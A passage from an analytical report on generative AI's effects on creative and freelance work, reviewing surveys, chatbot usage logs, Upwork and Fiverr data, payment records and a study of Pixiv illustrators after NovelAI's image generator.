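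Workers also rated how much human involvement they wanted in a task, on a five-level scale from AI doing everything to AI being unable to function without continuous human involvement. An equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose the highest level of human involvement. The experts mostly put proofreaders, who may work on the same manuscripts as editors, at the lowest level.

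Stated wishes like these also have a weakness unrelated to the sample, because workers are asked what they want automated without being told what they might give up in return. If asked whether she'd like AI to do her invoices, the illustrator would probably say yes, because she pictures the same clients, the same fees and a free Friday afternoon. She might be less keen if clients then expected her to charge less. WORKBank's participants had at least thought about losing their jobs before they answered, but nobody told them who would benefit from the time AI saved.

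Some of the answers are probably also out of date. In the interviews, 28 percent of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 percent did not trust it to be accurate or capable, and 16 percent complained that it lacked human qualities, a category that included worries about creative control. AI has improved a great deal since the spring of 2025, so some of the distrust may have faded, but better software gives a designer who wants to keep designing no reason to change her mind.

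### Whether AI can do the enjoyable tasks

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with the tasks that AI is likely to affect and asked what those tasks mean to the people who do them. The paper appeared in April at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

In one study, 202 American workers rated 171 tasks, each of which at least three of them knew well, on 33 items such as whether the task felt pointless, needed new ideas, made them happy, left them free to decide how to do it, or helped them build relationships. To cover more of what people do at computers, the researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, play the part of a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks. They compared 3,179 tasks that are likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that are not.

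The exposed tasks, such as an art director's basic layouts, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed ones, such as counselling a student, scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. Ranjit and colleagues warn that the central risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

These differences may be small, because the researchers reported any difference that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The other 26 items, including those about pointless work, showed no difference that met this standard. So the study found no evidence that AI is moving toward busywork, as people had hoped. However, GPT-4o's ratings of pointlessness varied less than people's did, which might have hidden a real difference.

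Ranjit and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only the human ratings. These agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on six of the seven differences, all except creativity. The claim that AI threatens the more creative tasks therefore depends on GPT-4o's ratings of creativity. That is a poor basis, because a language model learns about creative jobs from text and has no experience of doing them. GPT-4o rated the value that poets, lyricists and creative writers find in planning a project at 3.8 out of 4, while the human raters gave it 2.

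GPT-4o's ratings do contain some information. Agreement among raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.634 to 0.742 when the researchers added the model to the human panel. But agreement still rose by 0.079 when they shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks, so only about 0.029 of the gain came from the model matching ratings to the right tasks. Ranjit and colleagues consider this enough to show genuine agreement, and statistically it is, but it doesn't make the model's ratings a substitute for poets' own.

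The human ratings cover 171 tasks that the researchers chose partly because AI was likely to affect them. That probably left few unexposed tasks for comparison, so the ratings could easily miss a real difference in creativity. People did report a little more happiness and freedom in the exposed tasks, but whether those tasks are also more creative remains open.

Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if it scored above the 75th percentile on an index that matches tasks to AI patents. A patent shows that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, but not that it works, that anybody sells it, or that it costs less than the person who does the task now. A patent for software that arranges pictures on a page would raise the art director's score even if no magazine ever bought the software.

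*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on how well patents predict AI use. It compares several measures of exposure to AI with the share of workers in each occupation who use generative AI. A patent-based measure, though not the one discussed earlier, explained about 23 percent of the differences between occupations. The best measure, which compares the abilities a job needs with the abilities AI has shown, explained 53 percent.

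### What firms and workers use AI for

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to a regular survey of firms that have employees. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the answers of about 117,000 businesses. That is only around 10 percent of the businesses the Bureau approached, and those that didn't respond may use AI differently.

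Eighteen percent of firms had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. Because large firms use it more, these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Adopters most commonly used AI for sales and marketing (52 percent), followed by strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85 percent reported its use for writing or editing, 50 percent for looking up information or technical help, and 47 percent for analysing documents.

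Most of an ordinary firm's creative work, such as slogans, product descriptions and posters, is in sales and marketing. Sales and marketing also includes non-creative tasks, such as sorting customer lists, so the 52 percent of adopters that use AI there is an upper limit on the share that use it for marketing copy and pictures. That 52 percent of adopters is about 9 percent of all firms.

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 percent of firms that reported any effect on their workers' tasks used AI only to augment tasks, and only 2 percent of firms had cut employment because of AI. The 66 percent does not cover every firm that uses AI, as TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* points out. Among the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

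These figures are reassuring for employees but capture little of what happens to freelancers. Suppose the café owner has two waiters and fills in the survey. He would count as a business that uses AI in sales and marketing and has cut no jobs, because the illustrator was never on his payroll. If she works alone, she isn't in the survey either, since it covers only firms with employees. The 2 percent would therefore not include her loss of twelve commissions a year.

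The survey also gives some evidence that the cuts come from how a firm organises itself rather than from employees using chatbots. Firms that had built AI into more functions and invested more in their operations were more likely to have reduced employment. After controlling for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks for which employees used AI. These findings are only correlations, and a firm already planning to shrink might invest in AI for that reason.

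Bick and colleagues asked the workers instead of the firms. In four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly did with the help of generative AI. By May, 45 percent of American workers used it for their jobs. The differences between occupations are large:

| Occupation | Workers using generative AI at work |
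|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
| Public relations specialists | 80.4% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 78.7% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11.3% |

Data entry is among the most tedious office work, and language models ought to be good at it. Based on the occupation's exposure to generative AI, Bick and colleagues predicted that 56 percent of data entry keyers would use it, more than twice the actual share. Workers in several other clerical jobs, including bank tellers and customer service representatives, also use it less than predicted. The researchers suspect that standardised procedures, rules about confidential data and weak incentives to try new tools limit use in these jobs. Use exceeds the prediction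 in a mixed group of occupations whose workers tend to have more autonomy, including chief executives and special education teachers.

If people adopt AI more readily when they can decide how to do their jobs, AI use may be linked to enjoyable work partly because workers in enjoyable jobs chose to use it. Statistics on AI use in marketing don't distinguish between a public relations specialist who chooses to ask a chatbot for a first draft of a press release and an illustrator who has no say when a client asks a chatbot for a picture.

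Use of AI varies a great deal even among people who do the same task. The share who used it was below 70 percent for every task, and it was 55 percent for developing marketing plans, one of the highest. Bick and colleagues found that the task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether people use AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. They think that people who learn to use AI for one task carry the habit over to others. If so, its use will spread further within each occupation.

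### What people make with chatbots

AI companies' records show what people actually ask for, which surveys can't. For the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its chatbot, Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. More than 80 percent of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, mostly fan fiction, poetry and the invention of imaginary worlds. Work accounted for 13 percent, mostly short-video scripts, screenplays and speeches. By contrast, 80 percent of the conversations that produced marketing content were for work, as were 81 percent of those that produced blog posts and articles.

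People use Claude for two kinds of writing that hardly overlap. Few of the fan fiction writers would have hired anybody, so if Claude helps them write more or better stories, they benefit without taking paid work from another writer. Firms do pay for marketing copy and articles, so a conversation with Claude might replace a commission for that kind of writing.

How much of the writing a person does depends on the tool as well as the task. In Claude's ordinary chat, a typical conversation that ended in a blog post or article went through 13 rounds of requests and replies. In Claude Code, which lets the model carry out long jobs by itself, the typical session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person. Thirteen rounds of revision give the person a fair amount of control over the text, but someone who sends one instruction has mostly ordered an article, as a client does.

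In about two-thirds of writing messages on ChatGPT, users ask the chatbot to work on text they supply, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This category is not purely assistance, because it includes translation, which people used to pay translators to do.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT. It made up 7.8 percent of messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, after the company released a new image generator in April, and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. The category includes analysing and finding pictures as well as making them, so the share for making them must be lower. OpenAI also found that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task. Outside work, they mostly ask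 questions.

These data leave out much of firms' AI use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, so an advertising agency that generates 500 pictures a day through a business account would not appear. OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

Inferring people's jobs from their messages also causes errors. An earlier OpenAI analysis classified more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written materials, yet Bick and colleagues calculate that only 2.4 percent of American workers are in occupations that include this task. When a lawyer asks ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph in a contract, the software that sorts the messages usually can't tell that she is a lawyer. Chat logs therefore make editing look like a much larger occupation than it is, and estimates of the threat to editors based on them will probably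 be too high.

In November 2025, 52 percent of Claude conversations counted as augmentation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic classified how people talk to Claude, and it counts asking for an email and then for a more casual version as automation. The Census Bureau asked firms what had happened to their workers' tasks, so its 66 percent doesn't measure the same thing.

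However well the companies sort the messages, they can't observe what users would have done without AI. A father generating pictures for his daughter's bedtime story and a café owner generating them for his menu might send nearly identical requests, but only the café owner's replaces a £300 commission. Counting requests can show how widely people use AI for pictures, but not how many commissions were lost, because the logs don't record which users would otherwise have paid for the pictures.

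Anthropic has some direct evidence that substitution happens. In a survey it launched in April 2026 and linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, 27 percent said that Claude saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Some were surely thinking of lawyers or accountants rather than illustrators. The respondents were also far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computing and mathematics and only 12 percent were women. Still, 27 percent is a good deal higher than the share of firms that reported cutting jobs.

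Anthropic finished by asking what people hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for something like a partnership with AI in work that still felt meaningful. Just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs and leave them more free time. Even heavy users of AI want much the same division of labour as Maciejewska, though they were describing hopes rather than experience.

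### Home robots and the chores

None of this evidence covers physical chores such as laundry. Shao and colleagues limited WORKBank to software, leaving out physical robots, and a chatbot can only give advice about chores. Requests to Claude for recipes reach 2.3 times their average rate at six in the evening, but the people asking still have to cook. Cleaners are among the least likely workers to use generative AI, presumably because it can do so little for them. Although 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, they must be using it for something other than washing, perhaps for messages to customers. That figure may also be partly due to chance, because Bick and colleagues required only 20 respondents to include an occupation.

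Robots would have to do the rest, and they lag behind because homes vary and data on physical tasks are scarce. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since the early 2000s, and they clean floors without help except when they need emptying or occasionally get stuck under furniture.

More ambitious machines are much more expensive. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries due in 2026. The company said that NEO would do simple tasks by itself, such as fetching objects and opening doors. For a chore it had not learned, the owner could book a 1X employee to operate the robot remotely.

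At $499 a month, a robot that saved four hours of chores a week would cost about $29 for each hour saved. When an employee controls the robot, the household has hired a remote cleaner, and the chore has moved to another person. The price is about right for the large market that Rivière and Denain expect, but a robot that still needs a person to guide it through unfamiliar chores is less reliable than they have in mind.

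## Freelance writing and design after ChatGPT and image generators

Data from freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr come closer than employer surveys or chat logs to showing how many commissions writers and illustrators have lost to AI. Clients use these websites to hire people for single pieces of work, and the websites keep a dated record of what clients asked for and what they paid.

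These marketplaces also react quickly, because clients can drop freelancers more easily than staff. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by three economists who studied Upwork, adds that most salaried jobs also include meetings, emails and looking after clients, so a chatbot that writes passable copy replaces only part of a staff copywriter's job. A client who buys copy one page at a time might try a chatbot for one commission and never hire the freelancer again.

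Online freelance marketplaces are a poor guide to other workplaces. The average freelancer in the economists' sample started a job about once every three months and earned $171 a month on Upwork, so most of them presumably had other income. Their short, separate jobs are also what Garicano and colleagues call weak bundles, so losses on these websites will probably come sooner and be larger than those among staff writers and designers.

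### The first year after ChatGPT

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) studied job postings on a leading global freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped jobs by the skills that clients tended to list together, which produced separate groups for writing and coding, image creation, and work that depends on manual skill. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, postings for writing and coding had fallen 21 percent relative to manual work. Postings for image creation fell 17 percent after the first popular image generators came out.

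The 21 percent is a decline relative to manual jobs, so a writer can't work out from it alone how many jobs are left. If manual jobs grew by 10 percent, 1,000 writing and coding jobs would have become about 870, but if manual jobs shrank by 10 percent, the same 1,000 would have become about 710. The figure also combines writing with coding, so the loss for writers alone could be larger or smaller.

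Demirci and colleagues found a sign that ChatGPT was responsible for the fall in demand for freelance work. Demand fell further in the kinds of work where Google searches showed more public awareness that ChatGPT could do the job, and there is no obvious reason a general slowdown would produce that pattern.

They also found that the remaining jobs were more complex and paid better. But average pay can rise because low-paid jobs disappear, without anybody getting a raise. Suppose a website lists six writing jobs at £50 and four at £200, an average of £110. If clients give three of the £50 jobs to a chatbot, the average rises to about £136, while the writers' total income falls from £1,100 to £950. A writer who lived on the £50 jobs may not be able to win the £200 ones, and she now competes for them with everyone else who lost small jobs.

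Competition among freelancers can be severe because work disappears faster than freelancers leave. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, while the supply of freelancers shrank gradually and by less. If jobs fell by 21 percent and freelancers by 5 percent, each job would attract about 20 percent more applicants. The study estimates that monthly transaction value was 31.5 percent lower than it would have been without generative AI, at $2,030 instead of about $2,964.

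In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) used the public work histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, proofreaders and copy-editors with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent, relative to the others.

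Much of the gap between those small figures and 21 percent comes from how Hui and colleagues measured the change. Only about 18 percent of the freelancers started a job in any given month. To include those who started none, the researchers used a mathematical transformation whose results are close to percentages for large numbers but not for numbers near zero. Their other estimates are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, and writers who did find work started 4.7 percent fewer jobs.

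Suppose 180 of every 1,000 writers would have found work in a month, the average for the whole sample. After ChatGPT, 168 did, and with 4.7 percent fewer jobs each they had as much work as 160 writers before:

(180 − 12) × (1 − 0.047) ≈ 160

This is a fall of about 11 percent in jobs, so the often-quoted 2 percent probably understates the loss considerably. The sample includes only people with an active profile in April 2023, so it leaves out writers who had already quit and closed their accounts. But Hui and colleagues could not see work outside Upwork, and some writers may have found clients elsewhere.

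They then repeated the analysis for designers, image editors and artists, using the 2022 releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney instead of the release of ChatGPT. Jobs and earnings also fell for this group. This strengthens the case that the software caused the declines, because an unrelated slump would have had to hit two groups at different times, each just after the release of software that did their kind of work.

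Brookings reports that the most successful freelancers lost the most. The evidence for this is good for image work but weak for writing. Among image freelancers, those with above-median past earnings lost a further 7 percent of their jobs and 14 percent of their income by the researchers' measure. Among writers, the further loss was 1.2 percent of jobs and 2.9 percent of income, and the income figure could easily be due to chance. The median is also a low threshold for success on a website where the average member earns $171 a month.

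Brookings suggests that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. Clients also save more by replacing a £600 illustrator than a £300 one, provided the generated picture is good enough in either case. But Lysyakov and Viswanathan, whose research Teutloff and colleagues describe, found that after image generators arrived, the weaker designers on a design crowdsourcing platform left, while the more capable ones turned to complex work. Both findings could be true, because good designers have more income to lose and so can lose more than weaker ones even if they stay.

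### Which skills lost work

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, divided the work more finely, grouping more than 3 million postings made on one large platform between January 2021 and September 2023 into 116 clusters of similar skills. They had GPT-4o label each cluster, then checked and corrected the labels. They called 12 clusters substitutable, because somebody without expertise could do the work to a similar standard with a language model. Another 59 were complementary, meaning the client still needs an expert but the expert can finish in half the time or less with a language model. The remaining 45, which ChatGPT could help with only a little, served as the comparison group.

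Postings for substitutable skills, mostly writing and translation, fell by 25 percent relative to the comparison group. The number of postings itself fell by only 7 percent, so most of the 25 percent reflects growth in postings for other work. Relative to the same group, postings for "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent, property descriptions by 52 percent, and translation between Western European languages by 23 percent.

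Demand for complementary skills as a whole didn't change significantly, but postings for building AI chatbots nearly tripled and those for machine learning grew by 24 percent. Few copywriters can have benefited, since both are programming jobs and would require them to learn a different trade.

The fall in substitutable work was concentrated in jobs that clients expected to last three weeks or less, where postings dropped by about a quarter. For jobs of 18 weeks or more, the estimated drop was about 6 percent, too small to distinguish from no change. This fits the idea that work disappears first where clients lose nothing by stopping. But short jobs are also simpler, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

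The comparison group includes graphic design, illustration and Photoshop work, because ChatGPT couldn't make pictures when it came out. But image generators were already available, and Demirci and colleagues found that they reduced paid image work, as did Hui and colleagues. If so, the comparison group also lost jobs to AI, and the 25 percent estimate is too low. Hindsight may also have influenced the labelling. Teutloff and colleagues judged the clusters by what ChatGPT could do at its release, but they did so in 2024, when it was widely known which jobs ChatGPT was good at.

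Researchers disagree about whether image work fell in this period. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes a 2023 Upwork study that found lower demand for writing and coding but not for images. That would be unsurprising if the study was built around ChatGPT's release, since illustrators were competing with other software. Demirci and colleagues examined the arrival of image generators and found a 17 percent fall in image work.

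CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, a public summary of Teutloff and colleagues' study, concludes that ChatGPT is not the job killer many feared, because total demand for freelancers grew after its release. That was a fair reading in 2023, but all of these studies stop within a year of the release, when the software was much weaker than it is now and most clients were only starting to try it.

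### What clients have posted since

In November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Upwork published a longer view. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork postings overall. Total postings on Upwork were therefore falling too, and the growth that CSH found reassuring did not last there. (Teutloff and colleagues' platform asked to remain anonymous, so it may be a different one.)

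Chin and colleagues also give each category's share of all postings for the first half of 2026 and its change from a year earlier. The relative changes follow from those figures:

| Category on Upwork | Share of postings, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
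| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Writing was still shrinking more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so the decline found in early studies was not a brief panic. Illustration lost about a ninth of its share in a year, while graphic design, a far larger category, barely changed. This may be because graphic designers often have to fit text, logos and measurements together to a client's specification, and a picture is only part of what they deliver. The largest loss was outside creative work, in web development, which fell 1.98 percentage points.

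To see whether AI might explain these shifts, Chin and colleagues compared each category's share of ChatGPT use with its original share of Upwork postings. Content writing, for instance, made up 14.5 percent of the conversations they sampled but only 1.3 percent of recent postings. Of 63 categories, 43 fitted a simple pattern of substitution, in which work people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work they seldom do with it gained share. Fourteen categories lost share although people seldom used ChatGPT for them, and six gained share despite heavy use. If AI had no influence, about half the categories would fit the pattern by chance, so 43 is more than expected, but the pattern is far from universal.

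In the same report, fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same category and month, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. So clients are mostly buying bigger projects at about the same hourly rate. Upwork had earlier reported a larger pay gap in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study*, where freelancers in AI earned over 40 percent more per hour than others. That figure appears to compare machine-learning engineers with everyone else on the website, whereas Chin and colleagues compare similar projects.

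Chin and colleagues found that AI-related jobs, most of all in creative production, combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before generative AI. A client might want one person to generate video, edit it and add motion graphics. An illustrator who can learn all three may do well, but she will spend less of her week drawing. The share of AI-related postings that requested AI-generated written content fell between 2023 and 2025, so writers who hoped to make a living producing text with AI may also have faced a shrinking market.

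Both companies had an interest in presenting freelancers as still useful. Chin and colleagues call their results descriptive evidence, not proof that AI caused the changes.

### Fewer clients, larger projects

Upwork has fewer clients, but they spend more on average. The number of active clients fell from 855,000 at the end of September 2024 to 794,000 a year later (Upwork, 2025) and 763,000 at the end of June 2026 (Upwork, 2026), a loss of 11 percent in 21 months. Average spending per client rose 8 percent in a year to a record $5,418, according to the company's third-quarter remarks to investors (Upwork, 2026). Work by freelancers with AI skills grew 55 percent to $112 million in the quarter, about 12 percent of the $914 million that clients spent in total.

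Fiverr, which built its name on small, cheap jobs, has also moved toward larger ones. Its revenue rose by 10.1 percent to $430.9 million in 2025, and Fiverr reported that spending per buyer rose by 13.3 percent and the value of transactions above $1,000 by 22.8 percent. That autumn, Fiverr (2025) credited AI-related categories and complex projects for its growth. In July 2026 it cut its forecast, which Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) attributed to AI. Edgeman (2026), in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, gives third-quarter revenue as $90.9 million, which beat the reduced forecast but was about 16 percent below Fiverr's average quarter in 2025.

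As with the £50 writing jobs, average spending per client can rise because small customers have left. When a café that used to buy one menu a year drops out of the figures, the average goes up even though no one is spending more. The companies are right that work is moving to higher-value projects, but they leave out what happened to the people who did the low-value ones.

AI may also have drawn customers away from the websites without doing any of the freelancers' work. Many clients used to find freelancers through a search engine. Upwork told investors that AI assistants are disrupting traditional search, and Fiverr's management expects the pressure on its traffic to last into 2027. A client who asks a chatbot how to get a logo might never see a link to Fiverr, whether he then generates the logo or hires a local designer. Upwork has also been deliberately seeking larger clients, under the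 motto of quality over quantity, so some of the clients it lost are ones it chose not to pursue.

### Following the payments

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payment records to track both what buyers stopped purchasing and what they paid for instead, whereas postings and client counts show only the first. The records come from Ramp, where Stevens works, which provides company cards and software for paying invoices and can therefore see which suppliers its customers pay. They run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover firms that were already buying from freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT.

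Seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, received 0.66 percent of the firms' spending in the last quarter of 2021 and 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none in the same quarter of 2025.

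The share of firms' spending that goes to freelance marketplaces can fall just because total spending grows. Stevens checked this and found that the amount spent on these marketplaces was also shrinking by the third quarter of 2024. That was nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, so part of the earlier fall in share may have come from firms spending more on other things.

To estimate how much AI spending went with each lost dollar of freelance spending, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by how heavily they had relied on marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. The reasoning is that firms with large freelance bills had the most to gain from trying AI. By the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant one, and AI's share had risen by 0.8 points more. For a firm that spends $1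 million a quarter, this means $150,000 less for freelancers and $8,000 more for AI:

$8,000 / $150,000 ≈ $0.05 on AI for each $1 less on freelancers

Stevens reports the ratio as $0.03 but also describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which implies four or five cents, so the figure is approximate. In the next most reliant group, marketplaces' share fell by 2 points and the ratio was $0.30, although that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true ratio is between $0.03 and $0.30, which means a firm keeps between 97 and 70 cents of each dollar it cuts.

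Both numbers leave out part of the cost of replacing a freelancer. Stevens counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as AI suppliers, because payments to Google, Microsoft and Meta for AI are hard to tell apart from payments for their other products. A firm that replaced its illustrator with Midjourney would therefore appear to have spent nothing on AI. The ratio also omits the cost of staff time spent writing prompts and checking results. If a firm replaces $100 of freelance copy with $3 of AI and two hours of a marketing assistant's time at $25 an hour, it saves $47, not $97.

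A more basic problem is that freelance spending might have fallen without AI. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so their spending was already dropping before ChatGPT. The way the groups were formed could alone produce such a fall. A firm in the middle of a big freelance project in spring 2022 would land in the top group, and its spending would drop when the project ended. Some buyers would also have stopped without AI, since many firms hire a freelancer for one project and never need another. It is hard to say how unusual "more than half" is without knowing how many buyers from 2019 had stopped by 2022. Stevens points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted, which is some reassurance, but it is still unclear how much of that drop would have happened anyway.

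The records show whom a firm paid but not what for. The marketplaces sell programming and consulting as well as writing and design, so the fall could be mainly in programming. Outsiders can't check the figures because Ramp owns the data, and Ramp, which sells software for controlling costs, benefits from news that its customers are making large savings. Stevens acknowledges that the study can't determine the mechanism behind the shift.

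### Where the buyers went

A client who stops hiring through a freelance marketplace may have started using AI himself. He may also have given the work to an employee, hired the same freelancer privately, or stopped needing the work. These possibilities have different effects on illustrators' work. An illustrator has lost no work if a café owner who used to hire her through the marketplace now pays her directly. If a publisher's junior designer makes its covers with AI, someone is still paid to make them, whereas no one is paid when the café owner generates an image himself.

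Hui and colleagues considered whether freelancers had moved elsewhere. They cite earlier research by John Horton, which found that freelancers rarely use several platforms at once and that clients don't readily replace online hiring with offline hiring. That research predates ChatGPT, and clients who are cutting costs have a reason to avoid a marketplace's fees. Ramp could test whether clients now hire designers directly, since its records would show new payments to individual designers after the payments to Upwork stopped, but Stevens didn't look for them.

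In complementary fields such as programming, postings for novice freelancers fell by about 15 percent after ChatGPT's release, while those for experienced freelancers hardly changed. The fall seems odd because experiments had found that AI helps novices the most. Teutloff and colleagues conjecture that some work went in-house because AI made firms' own junior staff productive enough to do it, but they had no data on those staff.

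The wider economy may also account for some of the decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that several studies question whether AI explains the declines in work exposed to it, because a general downturn may affect those occupations more than others. This is a serious objection to Stevens's totals and the companies' client counts, since neither has a comparison group unaffected by AI. It is weaker against the early studies, in which writers and designers fell behind other freelancers on the same website in the same months. A downturn could explain that gap only if it hurt writers and designers more than the other freelancers.

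Few sources include buyers' own accounts, and the savings that Claude users reported in Anthropic's survey could have been on any service. Researchers have also begun to question freelancers, as in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study in Bangladesh, but freelancers seldom learn why a client didn't return. Chin and colleagues were best placed to find out, because Upwork has records of which clients stopped posting writing jobs and OpenAI has records of who uses ChatGPT to write. However, they compared only overall shares, without matching the two sets of records. Matching them, with the clients' consent, would show how many of the clients who stopped posting now write their own copy with ChatGPT.

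## Art, music and image platforms opened to AI-made work

The makers of Sora and Suno promised that their tools would lead many more people to make things. Websites where people publish pictures and songs are a better place to check this than freelance websites, where hardly anyone posts a job for fun. The publishing sites log who uploads what and when, and how many people look or listen. Researchers can use those logs to find out whether newcomers joined and found an audience, and whether existing users kept publishing.

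### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website for art in the style of anime and manga, much of it fan art of characters from games and comics. It had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Viewing is free, and illustrators earn money by selling some viewers monthly subscriptions, commissioned drawings or printed books. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, all by people who had posted on Pixiv before October 2022.

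In October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its writing service, with subscriptions from about $10. DALL-E and Midjourney already existed, but NovelAI's generator impressed the anime world far more. Pixiv users have tagged about 360,000 posts with its name, compared with about 22,000 for the other two together. By November, about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 percent of new comics.

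Comic artists had some protection from AI because a character's hair and clothes must stay the same from panel to panel, and NovelAI's generator works partly at random. When Kim and colleagues asked it twice for the same character playing the guitar in a business suit, the two pictures had different guitar fittings and shirt buttons. Such differences matter little in a single illustration but would spoil a comic. The researchers used comic artists as the comparison group because they posted on the same website as illustrators and were subject to the same seasons and fashions, but faced much less competition from AI.

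The sample contained about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the illustrators switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so the study mostly measures what happened to people who went on without it. The model, slightly simplified, is:

ln(expected uploads in a month) = creator's usual level + franchise's popularity that month + β × (1 for illustrators after the launch, otherwise 0)

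The franchise term accounts for events such as a new *Naruto* series, which might lead thousands of people to draw Naruto. The researchers estimated β at −0.107, and e^−0.107 is about 0.899, so illustrators uploaded 10.1 percent less than they would have if their uploads had followed the same trend as the comic artists'. The method also handles months in which someone posts nothing, a problem that had made Hui and colleagues' percentages for freelancers less clear. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends for eight months before the launch, and the gap in the months after it ranged from 5 to 18 percent.

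The average illustrator posted 1.56 times a month, so a 10 percent fall means about one fewer picture every six months. The top 1 percent, who had posted about twelve times a month or more, cut back by about 15 percent, while the less productive half posted 7 percent more. Kim and colleagues guess that some of the less productive half were quietly using AI for first sketches or finishing touches, which Pixiv's label for AI-made pictures would not always catch. If so, the same software discouraged the busiest illustrators and helped the occasional ones.

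Kim and colleagues also report that illustrators who sell their work cut uploads by 14.3 percent, while other illustrators cut theirs by 9.4 percent. The difference suggests that livelihood played a part, but the estimates behind it are less clear. The researchers compared commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, who were uploading about 12 percent more than expected from the uploads of hobbyist comic artists. Measured against those hobbyists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell only about 4 percent. Perhaps commercial illustrators would also have posted more that winter if not for AI. Or perhaps commercial comic artists had their own reasons to post more, such as the return of large comics fairs after the pandemic.

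### Lost viewers and crowded franchises

Pixiv records when users bookmark pictures they want to keep, which let Kim and colleagues measure how much new attention each post received every month. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration made without AI fell by between 28.5 and 32.4 percent relative to comics, about three times the fall in uploads. An illustrator who needs a few hundred admirers to find one paying subscriber now has to post more pictures to reach that many people or accept less money for the same work, and might reasonably decide to draw less.

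The second explanation is direct competition for the same characters. AI users flooded some franchises and ignored others, depending on the training pictures available, the models that hobbyists had tuned and how fiercely the owners enforced their copyright. For each franchise, the researchers calculated:

AI invasion = AI illustrations per month after the launch / all illustrations per month before it

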